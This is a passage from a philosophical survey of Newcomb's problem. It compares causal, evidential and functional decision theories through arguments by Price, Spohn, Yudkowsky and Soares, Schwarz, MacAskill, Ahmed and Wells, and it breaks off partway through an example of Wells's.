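Now suppose you are also free not to bet. You then learn from Satan only how the coin lands if you bet, so his information is now conditional on an act. Lewis's formula uses only unconditional credences, and Price argues that these are still 50% for heads and 50% for tails, which makes heads the better bet. But nobody has a reason to turn down a free bet, so the option to do so should not change which bet is best. Lewis would have to accept that it does, or give up either his view of crystal balls or his formula. He knew that foreknowledge of chance events was difficult for decision theory, and said he had no firm views about such cases.

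Price then adapts the game to the two boxes. The closed box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight. Satan says the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of people who take both. Price thinks that if you should follow the evidence rather than the chances when betting on the coin, you should also do so here and take one box.

A two-boxer can resist this last step. Someone who bet on tails and won could not have won more by betting on heads, but two-boxers believe that a one-boxer who finds the million could have had another $1,000. Price denies that she could, and he relies on his account of causation to do so. So the argument creates a real difficulty for Lewis without forcing two-boxers to accept that account.

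### Whether Price has changed the meaning of "cause"

Price expects critics to call his proposal a verbal trick. He answers that we ordinarily use more than one criterion for causation. We expect a cause to come before its effect and to be usable as a means to that effect. These criteria nearly always agree, but they conflict if the predictor is a seer. We then have to decide which one should define "cause".

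Price would take one box whether or not we say that one-boxing causes the million to be there. If we say it does, causal decision theory recommends one-boxing. If we keep the usual rule that causes come before their effects, one-boxing is not a cause. Price thinks it would then be a mistake to apply causal decision theory to every case, because we would have no good reason to insist that rational people always choose by what their acts cause.

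So Price is proposing a way to use the word "cause" in strange cases, not reporting a discovery about how predictions come about. Two people could agree on every physical fact about the seer and still disagree about whether the choice was a cause. Price largely accepts this, and says that preferring one usage over the other is mostly a matter of taste.

Price does not accept that two-boxers can take the practical importance of causation for granted. Lewis had said that nobody should call something "chance" without showing how knowledge of it could constrain rational belief. Price similarly asks two-boxers to show why causation, as they understand it, should constrain a decision when the evidence points the other way. They will probably answer that an act can make a difference only to what it causes in the traditional sense. Price would say that this assumes what they have to prove, but they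 can say the same about his reliance on evidence. Lewis called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked". Price sees the deadlock as a problem for two-boxers, but it seems an equal problem for one-boxers who want to convince them.

Price's definition does little to help the counterfactual argument. Step (3) was supposed to support step (4), the advice to choose as if you controlled what the speaker said. But under this definition, we can call the choice a cause only after showing that it is an effective way to get the million.

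### An analogy with quantum physics

Cavalcanti offers a different reason to doubt that causal judgements should always take priority over evidence. Quantum theory predicts that measurements on certain pairs of particles, called entangled particles, will give correlated results even when the particles are far apart. A natural explanation, called a local hidden variable theory, is that each particle carries hidden properties from their common source and that measuring one has no effect on the other. John Bell proved in 1964 that no such theory can reproduce all of these correlations.

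Cavalcanti noticed that causal decision theorists calculate probabilities in the same way. Suppose that two people choose measurements A and B and get results a and b. If neither choice can influence the other person's result, the causal probability of the two results is:

Pc(a and b | A and B) = Σ P(K) × P(a | A and K) × P(b | B and K)

K is one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses, and it serves as the hidden properties. P(K) is the same whatever the two people choose, and given K, each result depends only on the measurement made on that side. Bell's theorem therefore limits the probabilities that a causal decision theorist who accepts these assumptions can use.

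As a result, Cavalcanti argues, a causal decision theorist who gives any credence to certain causal readings of quantum theory should bet against quantum theory's predictions in some games that people could actually play. Even if she learned from experiments exactly how often each pair of results occurs, her decision theory would still rule out betting in line with those frequencies.

She could avoid these bets by rejecting the causal readings that lead to them, for example by accepting that one measurement influences the other result. But then her bets would depend on which causal reading she believed, even if all the readings predicted the same results. Cavalcanti presents this as the alternative to concluding that causal decision theory is wrong. The analogy gives another reason to doubt causal decision theory, alongside cases such as the seller of the $3 boxes, and has the advantage that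 nobody in it has to predict what people will do. But it gives no reason to think that a choice causes an earlier prediction.

### An earlier decision as the cause

One-boxing can also be defended using only ordinary forward causation, as Spohn does in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012). He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to think that two-boxers sounded "self-pitying" when they complained that the problem rewards irrational people.

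Spohn introduces his solution with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka invented in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain-reading device checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and you know this now, so it seems you cannot intend to.

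Spohn thinks the puzzle comes from treating the decision and the act as one event. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the reading on the device and the drinking. The $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness, so you should decide to drink and then do it.

He applies this idea to Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Ellery Eells had also looked for a common cause of the prediction and the act, but put it before the decision. The two causal structures are:

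- Eells: an earlier state causes the prediction. The same state influences the decision, which causes the act.
- Spohn: the decision causes both the prediction and the act.

In Eells's structure, you should take both boxes, because your decision did not affect the prediction and, once you know what you have decided, your act gives you no further evidence about it. In Spohn's structure, your decision does affect the prediction. The expected values are then the same as in evidential decision theory, but they measure what the decision causes.

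Spohn also explains why the choice can look like a backward cause. The decision is the common cause of the act and the prediction. When we leave it out of the causal graph, Spohn represents their remaining connection with a "shadow arrow" from the act to the prediction. This arrow does not mean that the act itself influenced the past.

A two-boxer will ask why you shouldn't decide early to take one box and then take both. Spohn replies that if you expect to reconsider, you haven't decided. In his sense, deciding includes intending to keep to the decision and not reopen the question.

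The more serious difficulty is that most people who face the boxes have not decided beforehand. Neal objects that you can think again after the prediction and come to a new conclusion. If you do, the state that the predictor detected was an earlier influence on your final decision, not the decision itself. This is Eells's structure, and the argument for two-boxing applies again.

Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account. He suggests that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along without having thought about it, just as you have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa. On this view, you discover the commitment when you deliberate at the boxes. That may be true of some people, but it does not fit well with someone who arrives undecided and is persuaded by an argument she has never heard before.

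Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to remove the difficulty by treating a decision as an extended process, like a golf swing. The follow-through cannot affect the ball's flight, because the ball has already left the club. But a golfer who plans to stop the swing as soon as she hits the ball will hit it badly, because both parts of the swing belong to a single movement. They argue that a rational person's decision similarly begins before the prediction and ends with the act, and is held together by the coherence of her beliefs, desires and intentions over time. The common cause is the first stage of this process, so Spohn no longer has to assume that the decision is complete before the prediction.

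Viger and colleagues also answer the objection about changing your mind. Someone who convinces herself that she will take one box, then takes both at the last moment, will have shown signs of this earlier. The predictor will usually have noticed them and left that box empty. They agree that if a contestant fell ill after the prediction and a friend replaced her, the friend should take both boxes, because nothing about the friend influenced the prediction.

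This answer explains how the predictor can be right about people who change their minds, but it does not show that those people are wrong to do so. When you stand at the boxes, the first stage of the process is over and you can still take both, whereas a golfer may be physically unable to combine a good first half of a swing with an abrupt stop. Coherence also does not always favour one-boxing, since a philosopher who has defended two-boxing for 30 years would act coherently by taking both boxes.

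Viger and colleagues themselves say that the final choice doesn't cause the million to be in the box. Their account and Spohn's therefore support step (3) only if "my choice" in that step includes something that happened before the prediction. In the opening case, you would need to have at least begun to decide before the speaker spoke, and the speaker would need to have detected it. A speaker who relied only on your age and education would have said the same thing whatever you had begun to decide.

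## The view that the dependence is logical and not causal

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world both compute 6288 + 1048, and each shows 7336. Neither answer causes the other, because no signal passes between the machines, and breaking one would not affect the other. But their agreement is not a coincidence. Both displays depend on what the sum is, and if it were different, both would be different.

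Some philosophers and computer scientists think that a prediction and a choice can be related in the same way. You work out what to do, and the speaker has already worked out what you would decide. If this reasoning had a different result, both your choice and the speaker's words would be different. People who hold this view accept every step of the counterfactual argument except (3), that the choice causes what the speaker said, because the same result can occur in two places without one causing the other.

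### Why the calculators agree

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use the calculators to distinguish logical dependence from coincidence and causation. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the match is a coincidence, and buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. If a clerk in Paris writes down whatever the calculator shows, her note depends causally on the display. The two calculators' answers to the sum are more closely related than their colours, but neither answer causes the other.

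One could object that calculators agree because of a common cause, since all calculators on Earth come from the same history of mathematics and engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans and aliens on different sides of the universe might discover arithmetic independently. Their calculators would still agree, and it would be odd to explain this by a past event that affected both.

They call the relation "subjunctive dependence" and count causal dependence as a special case, so the term also covers the clerk's note. Logical dependence is the kind that need not be causal, and it can be imperfect. A calculator occasionally fails, and a predictor's model of you may be slightly wrong, but in both cases one result is still a good guide to the other.

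### Deterministic twins

The comparison with calculators is most convincing when the chooser is also a machine. Imagine you are a computer program whose code and inputs completely determine what you do. Someone makes an exact copy of you and runs it far away, in an identical simulated room with a whiteboard. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. You care only about your own money, and you are too far apart for any signal to arrive before you both choose.

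If you both send the million, you each get $1,000,000. If you both keep the thousand, you each get $1,000. If one sends and the other keeps, the one who keeps gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. A causal decision theorist keeps the $1,000, because doing so cannot affect the copy's choice and leaves her $1,000 richer whatever the copy does.

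However, the two outcomes in which you and the copy choose differently cannot happen, because the same program with the same inputs gives the same output. If you write "hello" on your whiteboard, the word will also appear on the copy's. Even if someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you would fail, because the copy would try every trick that you tried. So you can only end up with $1,000,000 or $1,000, and it seems obvious that you should send the million.

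Suppose you are initially 99% sure that the copy will keep the $1,000. Under causal decision theory (CDT), sending is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and keeping is worth $11,000. Yet you know that if you send the million, you will receive a million. A causal decision theorist can reply that the $10,000 measures what sending would bring about, not what you should expect to have after sending. But she must then give weight to a case in which you send and the copy keeps, which contradicts the description of the problem. She doesn't have this difficulty with an ordinary speaker, who could have said the same words even if you had chosen differently.

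People who find the example convincing usually say that you have some control over the copy's choice even though you don't cause it. The same reasoning seems to give you control over the past. Suppose someone stored a copy of you on Monday, together with the inputs you would receive on Friday. If you send the million on Friday and they run the copy on Saturday, it will send the million too. What the copy would do with those inputs was already settled on Monday, and nothing you did on Friday changed it. But by choosing on Friday, you also chose what the copy had been set to do since Monday.

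"Control" may be a misleading word for this, since one could equally say that neither twin controls the other and that the procedure they share controls both. How much they share also matters. On the logical view, the speaker needs to reproduce only the part of your thinking that settles the choice. A speaker who had no idea what you would draw on a whiteboard might still be able to follow the few considerations that lead you to take one box.

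David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma against a twin has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The million your twin can send you corresponds to the closed box, and the $1,000 you can take for yourself corresponds to the open one. So if you should send the million to your twin, you also have a strong case for one-boxing, at least when the predictor knows you as well as a perfect copy would.

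### From Drescher to functional decision theory

The computer scientist Gary Drescher argued in *Good and Real* (2006) that a choice can be a means to an end that it does not cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed a similar idea into timeless decision theory in 2010.

In one argument, which he repeats with Soares, Yudkowsky compares Newcomb's problem with a case in which smoking is harmless but a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Suppose a causal decision theorist could bind herself, before the prediction, to take one box. She would do so, because it would make the predictor much more likely to put the million in the box. If she could bind herself, before any cancer developed, to give up smoking, she would refuse, because that would not protect her from cancer. Yudkowsky concludes that the two problems differ in a way that matters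 to the decision, since the predictor reasons about what you will choose and the gene does not.

A two-boxer can accept this difference, since she already agrees that people do better if they become one-boxers before the prediction. But the conclusion that someone who made no commitment should still take one box requires a theory on which people should make the choice they would have wanted to commit to in advance.

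In timeless decision theory, the chooser draws an ordinary causal graph but adds nodes for logical facts, such as the output of a particular computation. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an entry in an online reference work, describes this as one of two ways to make the general idea precise. The other uses formal proofs. According to the entry, the graph version may not work for anything more complicated than running the same algorithm in two places.

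Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, gives the idea a general rule. The rules of the three theories are easiest to compare when the chooser learns nothing about the prediction beforehand. Let V be the value of the outcome and E its expected value. ACT is the physical act, and "do" stands for an intervention, which sets a variable from outside. Each theory recommends the act *a* that makes the following quantity largest:

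EDT: E(V | ACT = *a*)

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = *a*))

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = *a*))

FDT(P, G) is the output of the decision procedure when it starts from P, the chooser's probabilities, and G, her graph of what depends on what. An evidential decision theorist supposes that she learns of her act, a causal decision theorist supposes that something changes her act from outside, and a functional decision theorist supposes that her decision procedure has a different result.

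The rule refers to itself, since someone who follows FDT has to consider what FDT recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this is harmless, because a program can contain a full description of its own code without having already computed the code's output.

To apply the rule to Newcomb's problem, we add a node for the output of the decision procedure to the causal graph, with one arrow to the choice and another to the prediction. Everything downstream of the choice and the prediction stays the same. Setting the new node to "one box" changes both the choice and the prediction. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, just as in evidential decision theory.

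Functional and evidential decision theorists disagree, however, about the smoking gene. An evidential decision theorist who knows only the statistics gives up smoking, because smokers are more likely to have the gene. The functional decision theorist smokes, because her graph has no arrow from her decision procedure to the gene or the cancer. She therefore agrees with the causal decision theorist about smoking and with the evidential decision theorist about the boxes.

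Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should not switch to taking both boxes at the last moment, even though she is confident that her procedure will output "one box" and therefore that the million is there. To evaluate switching, she has to suppose that her procedure outputs "both boxes". If it did, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty. She doesn't need to believe that anything travels into the past.

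Proponents of this view reject the dominance argument for the same reason. Comparing the two options within one column of the payoff table means changing the choice while keeping the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for a sum whose answer is still 7336. The comparison is fair if the predictor is like a second calculator. Two-boxers don't accept that it is, and most predictors resemble one much less than a perfect copy would.

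Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT gives bad advice because it ignores such connections. In their version of the Death in Damascus problem, Death will meet you in whichever city you choose, survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. A functional decision theorist accepts that she will die in either city, so she stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000.

Suppose someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. She buys it, because letting the coin decide where she goes gives her a 50% chance of survival. A causal decision theorist would not buy it, because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice. She values the coin at the average of the two cities, and the better city is worth at least that much, so she keeps her dollar, although she knows she will certainly die without the coin. This is a serious problem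 for CDT, much like that of the buyer who keeps paying $1 for boxes that contain $0.75 on average. However, an evidential decision theorist would also buy the coin, so the example doesn't show that we need logical dependence.

### Choosing a rule instead of an act

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents all three theories in the same kind of graph. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has a second variable attached to it, called its mechanism, which sets how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism of your choice is your decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from this rule to your choice and another runs to the mechanism of the prediction, because how the predictor arrives at a prediction depends on your rule.

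The theories differ in what they do to this graph:

- EDT conditions on the choice. The choice gives you evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction.
- CDT intervenes on the choice. This cuts the arrow from the rule to the choice, so the choice tells you nothing about the prediction.
- FDT intervenes on the rule. The effects reach the payoff through both the choice and the prediction.

If the predictor scanned your brain, your decision rule was an ordinary physical cause of the prediction, which the calculator example can obscure. A causal decision theorist who evaluated rules instead of acts would therefore take one box without appealing to logical dependence.

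The twins are different. Their decision rules both come from the same source code. If an engineer changed the running program on one machine, the program on the other would stay as it was. To make both change, we have to suppose that the code itself gives a different rule wherever a machine runs it. MacDermott and colleagues call the first kind of dependence physical and the second logical. In their analysis, the theories give the following advice:

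| | Newcomb's problem | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Send the million |
| CDT, evaluating acts | Both boxes | Keep the thousand |
| CDT, evaluating rules | One box | Keep the thousand |
| FDT | One box | Send the million |

So the twins provide a better argument for logical dependence than Newcomb's problem does. But evaluating rules causally has the same problem as Spohn's view that an earlier decision causes the prediction. The predictor examined the rule you had at the time, and by the time you stand at the boxes, it is too late to have had a different one. Functional decision theorists avoid this by supposing that the procedure gives a different output, not that the chooser changed earlier. A procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, which isn't tied to any particular time.

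This solution makes it hard to find out what depends on what. To apply EDT, you could observe people like yourself and record their choices and winnings. To apply CDT, you could assign choices at random in a way the predictor could not foresee. You could also assign decision rules at random. But no experiment can make a fixed computation produce a different output. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how a functional decision theorist would learn what she needs to know. They suggest that a version of EDT that evaluates rules would probably do just as well, because it needs only statistical information and seems to disagree with FDT only about problems that may not be well defined.

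### Supposing something impossible

The sum of 6288 and 1048 is 7336 and could not have been anything else. In the same way, a decision procedure that outputs "one box" for a certain input cannot output "both boxes" for the same input. Yet FDT requires the chooser to suppose that it does. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a good account of such suppositions as the theory's main disadvantage compared with CDT.

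Suppose that the twins have both kept the $1,000, and consider two statements about one of them:

If you had sent the million, your copy would have sent it too.

If you had sent the million, your copy would still have kept the thousand.

The defender of logical dependence needs the first statement to be true and the second to be false. But the code and the inputs imply that you kept the thousand, so supposing that you sent it contradicts the facts of the case. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so one can prove both statements.

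The same thing can lead a program to make a bad choice. In an example that researchers call the five-and-ten problem, a program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it receives whatever it takes. It has access to its own code. It looks for a proof of what each choice would pay, and as soon as it finds one, it takes the note with the higher payoff. Suppose it first looks for a proof of this statement:

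S: If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

S looks false. But in formal logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, which makes the following argument possible:

- Suppose that S has a proof. The program finds it, compares $5 with $0, and takes the $5.
- The program then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is also true.
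- The program can therefore prove from its own code that if S has a proof, then S is true.
- According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove this about S can also prove S.

So if the program can search long enough proofs, it finds a proof of S and takes the $5. Every step is valid, but the "$0" is meaningless as an estimate of what the $10 note is worth, since the statement about that note is true only because the program doesn't take it. Arbital acknowledges that the proof-based version of logical decision theory has "weird edge cases" and only sometimes captures the intended kind of supposition.

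In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) objects that mathematicians seem to treat impossible suppositions just as standard logic does, so that anything follows from them. To prove that there is no largest prime number, for example, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. If the suppositions in Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT work like this, then supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing implies that the closed box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars and a round square.

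He adds that the chooser's probabilities would become inconsistent. She would presumably remain certain of the basic truths of arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts them, and the laws of probability do not allow certainty in both.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical. Mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that may be impossible. A functional decision theorist doesn't need a complete theory of impossible worlds either. She only needs to work out how this predictor's prediction would differ if her procedure had a different output, and people often manage to think about how others would predict them.

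This reply works best for a chooser who hasn't made up her mind. She doesn't know what her procedure will output, so either output is possible as far as she knows, like either answer to an open question in mathematics. But a functional decision theorist may be almost certain from the start that she will take one box, and she still has to say what would happen if she took both.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that any deterministic chooser has this problem. If her decision procedure *f* gives *f(x) = b* in her situation *x*, she still has to ask what would follow if *f(x) = c*, because otherwise she couldn't compare *b* with the alternative. Topper is right that she has to consider something that won't happen. But a causal decision theorist can suppose that her body moves differently without supposing that the procedure has a different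 result, much as a faulty calculator can show a wrong answer without changing arithmetic. In a deterministic world, this supposition may conflict with the past and the laws of nature, but not with logic or mathematics.

Schwarz suggests that the chooser could avoid impossible suppositions by supposing that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, instead of supposing that FDT has a different output. There could be such a person, so no contradiction follows. The proposal seems to work for predictors who study people's characters. But it makes the theory less distinctive, because the prediction would then differ for an ordinary causal reason, namely that the predictor would have examined a different kind of person. This is close to the backtracking reading of "would".

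Schwarz also objects that supposing FDT had a different output means supposing that everyone who follows the theory would have acted differently. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who would rather be miserable than never have existed. The man also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist. If he follows FDT, he therefore has children and is miserable, whereas a causal decision theorist in his position would have no children and avoid the misery. A defender of FDT could reply that causal decision theorists whose fathers reasoned as they do would rarely be born. But that reply is unlikely to persuade someone who already exists and is deciding whether to have children.

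### When two processes run the same procedure

Even if we knew how to suppose that a computation had a different result, we would still need to know where else the same computation takes place. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) argues that there is often no fact about where it does. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign only when ours doesn't. It might work out the sum and then reverse the sign. Or people in that country might use the minus sign for positive numbers, in which case the two machines do the same calculation and write the answer differently. MacAskill thinks that which description is right depends only on how we interpret the displays.

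If he is right, the same is true of a predictor who simulates you. You should take one box if you interpret the simulation as running your decision procedure, and both if you interpret it as running a different one. On a loose enough interpretation, even part of the American economy might run your decision procedure, and you would then have to suppose that the economy would be different if you took both boxes.

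MacAskill's second objection is that most predictors don't run your decision procedure under any natural interpretation. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She might have seen what you did last time. She might have painted the open box green, knowing that green is your favourite colour and that you will find the box hard to leave behind. Any of these methods could be accurate enough to create a Newcomb's problem. FDT would seem to treat these predictions as mere correlations and recommend taking both boxes. Yet many people favour one-boxing because one-boxers get rich, regardless of whether the predictor ran a simulation.

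He also thinks that FDT's advice changes too suddenly. Suppose some physical condition makes people take one box and also, by a separate route, causes the million to be there. FDT treats the condition like the smoking gene and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone noticed the condition, realised that you would take one box, and so put the million in the closed box. This person is making a prediction, so FDT presumably recommends taking one box. We can imagine a series of cases between these two, in which the person filling the box understands less and less of what they are doing. At some point in the series, a tiny difference in that person's understanding would change FDT's recommendation.

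Sudden changes in a theory's advice are not always a problem. Causal decision theory can also give different advice after a small physical change, such as cutting the only wire that connects your choice to a machine that fills the box, but that change removes your influence on the box. It is much less clear why the advice should depend on how well someone understands a method that is equally accurate either way.

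Some functional decision theorists offer a different argument for one-boxing when the predictor uses a simulation. You might be the simulation, in which case your choice will cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. A causal decision theorist who cares about the money that the real person receives should then also take one box, unless she is at least 99.9% sure that she is not the simulation. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so you know that you are not it. Whether or not this reply succeeds, the argument relies on ordinary causation and would not apply to a predictor who merely thinks about you.

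### A pragmatic version

Pragmatic FDT, a more recent version of the theory, doesn't require us to decide when two processes are really running the same algorithm. It depends instead on whether someone can construct a mapping between them, a rule that pairs the inputs and outputs of one with those of the other. For the two calculators, the mapping pairs each sum with the same sum and adds or removes a minus sign in the answer. With this rule, we can use either calculator to find out what the other will show, whether or not they are "really" doing the same calculation.

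The mapping can ignore irrelevant details. It can treat every way of picking up both boxes as the same output, and it need not cover what happens if someone smashes a calculator. But the chooser must be able to construct the mapping, have good reason to think it is correct, and be able to do better by using it. Nobody has proposed a usable mapping between a person's decisions and the American economy, so she can ignore that possibility. If she finds no mapping that meets these three conditions, she follows CDT.

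This gives different advice for different predictors:

- If the predictor goes only by nationality, you should take both boxes, because your nationality doesn't vary with what you decide.
- If the predictor looks for a gene that is strongly correlated with two-boxing, you should also take both, for the same reason.
- If the predictor is a perceptive person who relies on intuition, there is some connection with your reasoning, but it is usually too weak to use, so you should usually take both.
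- If the predictor runs an accurate simulation of you, you should take one box, because the simulation's choice will match yours.
- If you can also tell whether you are in the simulation, you should take one box inside it and both boxes outside it.

The advice therefore changes twice as the predictor and the chooser become more sophisticated. Defenders of pragmatic FDT accept this but argue that the changes are not arbitrary, because each occurs where a usable mapping appears or changes. This is a reasonable answer to MacAskill's objection about sudden changes. It also answers the foreign calculator example, since the advice no longer depends on how the minus sign is read.

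But defenders of the pragmatic version admit that the original theory relies on an undefined notion of sameness between algorithms and on suppositions that nobody knows how to evaluate. They also accept that finding a mapping and deciding whether to trust it can take human judgement, and that two people facing the same predictor may reasonably choose differently because only one of them can find a mapping. They largely accept MacAskill's point that FDT recommends two-boxing against many predictors who do better than chance. In the opening case, if the speaker is a shrewd acquaintance who relies on intuition, pragmatic FDT would probably not support the thought that the speaker's words depended in some way on your choice.

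The mapping also doesn't entirely remove impossible suppositions. You can test a simulation by giving it other problems and checking that it chooses as you do, or by comparing its code with your own. But for the choice you now face, you and the simulation will each produce only one output. You still have to suppose that you choose the other option, and that the mapping still holds, to work out what that option is worth. A two-boxer can agree that the mapping is accurate and still ask why you should hold it fixed rather than the contents of the box, which are already settled.

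## The view that evidence is enough without any link

Evidential decision theorists take one box because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there, and they think that is reason enough. They don't claim that the choice causes the prediction or that both depend on the same computation, so their advice would be the same even if steps (1) to (3) of the counterfactual argument were all false.

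Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, states the rule as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." An act can be good news because it will cause something good or because it is a sign of something good, and the theory gives both the same weight. A student who studies is more likely to pass, so an evidential decision theorist studies, and in most everyday situations she acts just as a causal decision theorist would.

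### Ahmed's case

Part of the theory's appeal is its simplicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Jeffrey, who developed it in the 1960s, left out causal relations for this reason. Philosophers disagree about what causation is, and a theory that uses only probabilities and values doesn't depend on the answer. In his 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed therefore asks causal decision theorists to show that people choose better when they also consider causes.

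In Arif Ahmed's bets on the distant past, an evidential decision theorist would raise her hand and win $1, while a causal decision theorist would lose $1. This suggests that causal decision theorists sometimes choose worse than evidential ones.

Ahmed also objects to the idea of a chooser who acts on the world from outside it. He writes that your decision-making is "as subject to external influence as your digestive processes". If so, a choice can be evidence about whatever influenced it, including things that also influenced a predictor. A causal decision theorist can accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 1996 that a person should merely pretend, while choosing, that nothing causes her act. The pretence helps her work out what the act would cause, but she still has to explain why she should set aside the other evidence it provides.

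### The "why ain'cha rich?" argument

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers get rich. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, imagines two people who face the boxes every month and forget each round before the next. Eva takes one box and Casey takes both. Eva can ask Casey, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", because if the predictor is right 90% of the time, Eva averages $900,000 a month and Casey averages $101,000.

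One way to turn this into an argument is to say that an option is rational only if it has the highest expected return. But the expected return in this sense is exactly what evidential decision theory (EDT) tells people to maximise, so a causal decision theorist will reject the premise. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation:

- In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer, on average, than people who follow causal decision theory (CDT).
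- The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice in this problem and CDT gives irrational advice.
- So EDT gives rational advice in this problem and CDT does not.

Both sides accept the first premise. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, argued instead that the difference in wealth arises because the predictor rewards people for the irrational choice she expects them to make. In a phrase that Wells quotes, the irrational choice is "richly pre-rewarded".

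Wells supports this reply with a case in which an observer fills the closed box if he judges that you have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both and usually gets $1,000. Nobody would conclude that Blue chooses well, because he is rich due to his eyes and leaves $1,000 behind every month. Wells thinks the same is true of Eva if the predictor fills the box when it sees a brain property that one-boxers usually have.

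For an evidential decision theorist, the two cases differ in what the choice reveals about the closed box. Blue already knows the colour of his eyes, so taking one box tells him nothing new about what it contains, and EDT advises him to take both. Eva doesn't know whether her brain has the property, so her choice gives her evidence about the contents. Among people who know the same things about themselves, blue-eyed two-boxers do better than blue-eyed one-boxers, but one-boxers still do better in Newcomb's problem.

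In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz explains that Ahmed's 2014 book treats this as the right comparison. Ahmed grants that Eva would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes, but thinks this doesn't matter because people who ignore such facts consistently do better. Schwarz would instead compare people who are alike in everything outside their control, including what is in the closed box. Among people whose closed box holds the million, two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000.

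To illustrate why this might be the fairer comparison, Schwarz imagines a dinner host who offers known causal decision theorists a five-star menu and known evidential decision theorists a choice between stale bread and rotten rat meat. The causal decision theorists eat better, but not because they chose better. However, Schwarz admits he cannot defend his way of grouping people without assuming something Ahmed would reject, and he thinks Ahmed has the same problem. He concludes that "why ain'cha rich?" arguments always assume what they are supposed to prove. This seems right about Newcomb's problem, where the two sides agree on how much everyone wins but disagree about whose winnings to compare.

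The reply that Casey never had a chance to get rich may also commit two-boxers to a view about free will. In a Frankfurt case, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a man does something for his own reasons, but someone else would have made him do it if he had shown signs of deciding otherwise. Frankfurt's followers usually say the man had no opportunity to do anything else. According to *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, anyone who agrees with them about this cannot also say that two-boxers lacked the opportunity to win more.

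In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer offers a different defense. She concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth a person's choices create over time, not how much the person ends up with. A one-boxer who thinks Eva's choice makes her rich will presumably not accept this measure.

### Cases in which evidential decision theorists do worse

Lewis looked for a problem like Newcomb's in which one-boxers would end up poorer, and concluded that there was none. If an evidential decision theorist were sure that an option came with a reward already in place, choosing it would be good news, so she should take it according to her theory.

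Frank Arntzenius claimed in 2008 that EDT predictably loses money in a series of baseball bets where a perfect predictor tells the gambler beforehand whether her bet will win. In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) draw on Michael Dummett's work on when a belief in backward causation makes sense to argue that the example is subtly incoherent. They also argue that Arntzenius averages the winnings over the wrong group of bets.

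Wells accepts that the example fails, and says the mistake is to combine the advice EDT gives after the gambler hears the predictor with the odds from before she hears it. Before she hears the predictor, EDT doesn't recommend the bet that loses on average. Afterwards it does, but among gamblers who have heard the same thing, those who follow EDT do better.

Wells then gives a case of his own in which everyone has the same chance of a good result. A fair coin toss has determined whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying would obviously be foolish.

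After the coin toss, a predictor foresaw whether you would pay, and switched a light on or off as follows:

| | The box holds the cheque | The box holds the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor foresaw that you would take it for free | Light on | A second coin decides |
| Predictor foresaw that you would pay | A second coin decides | Light off |

You may look at the light before you choose. If you would rather not look, you must pay a fee of $2,000.

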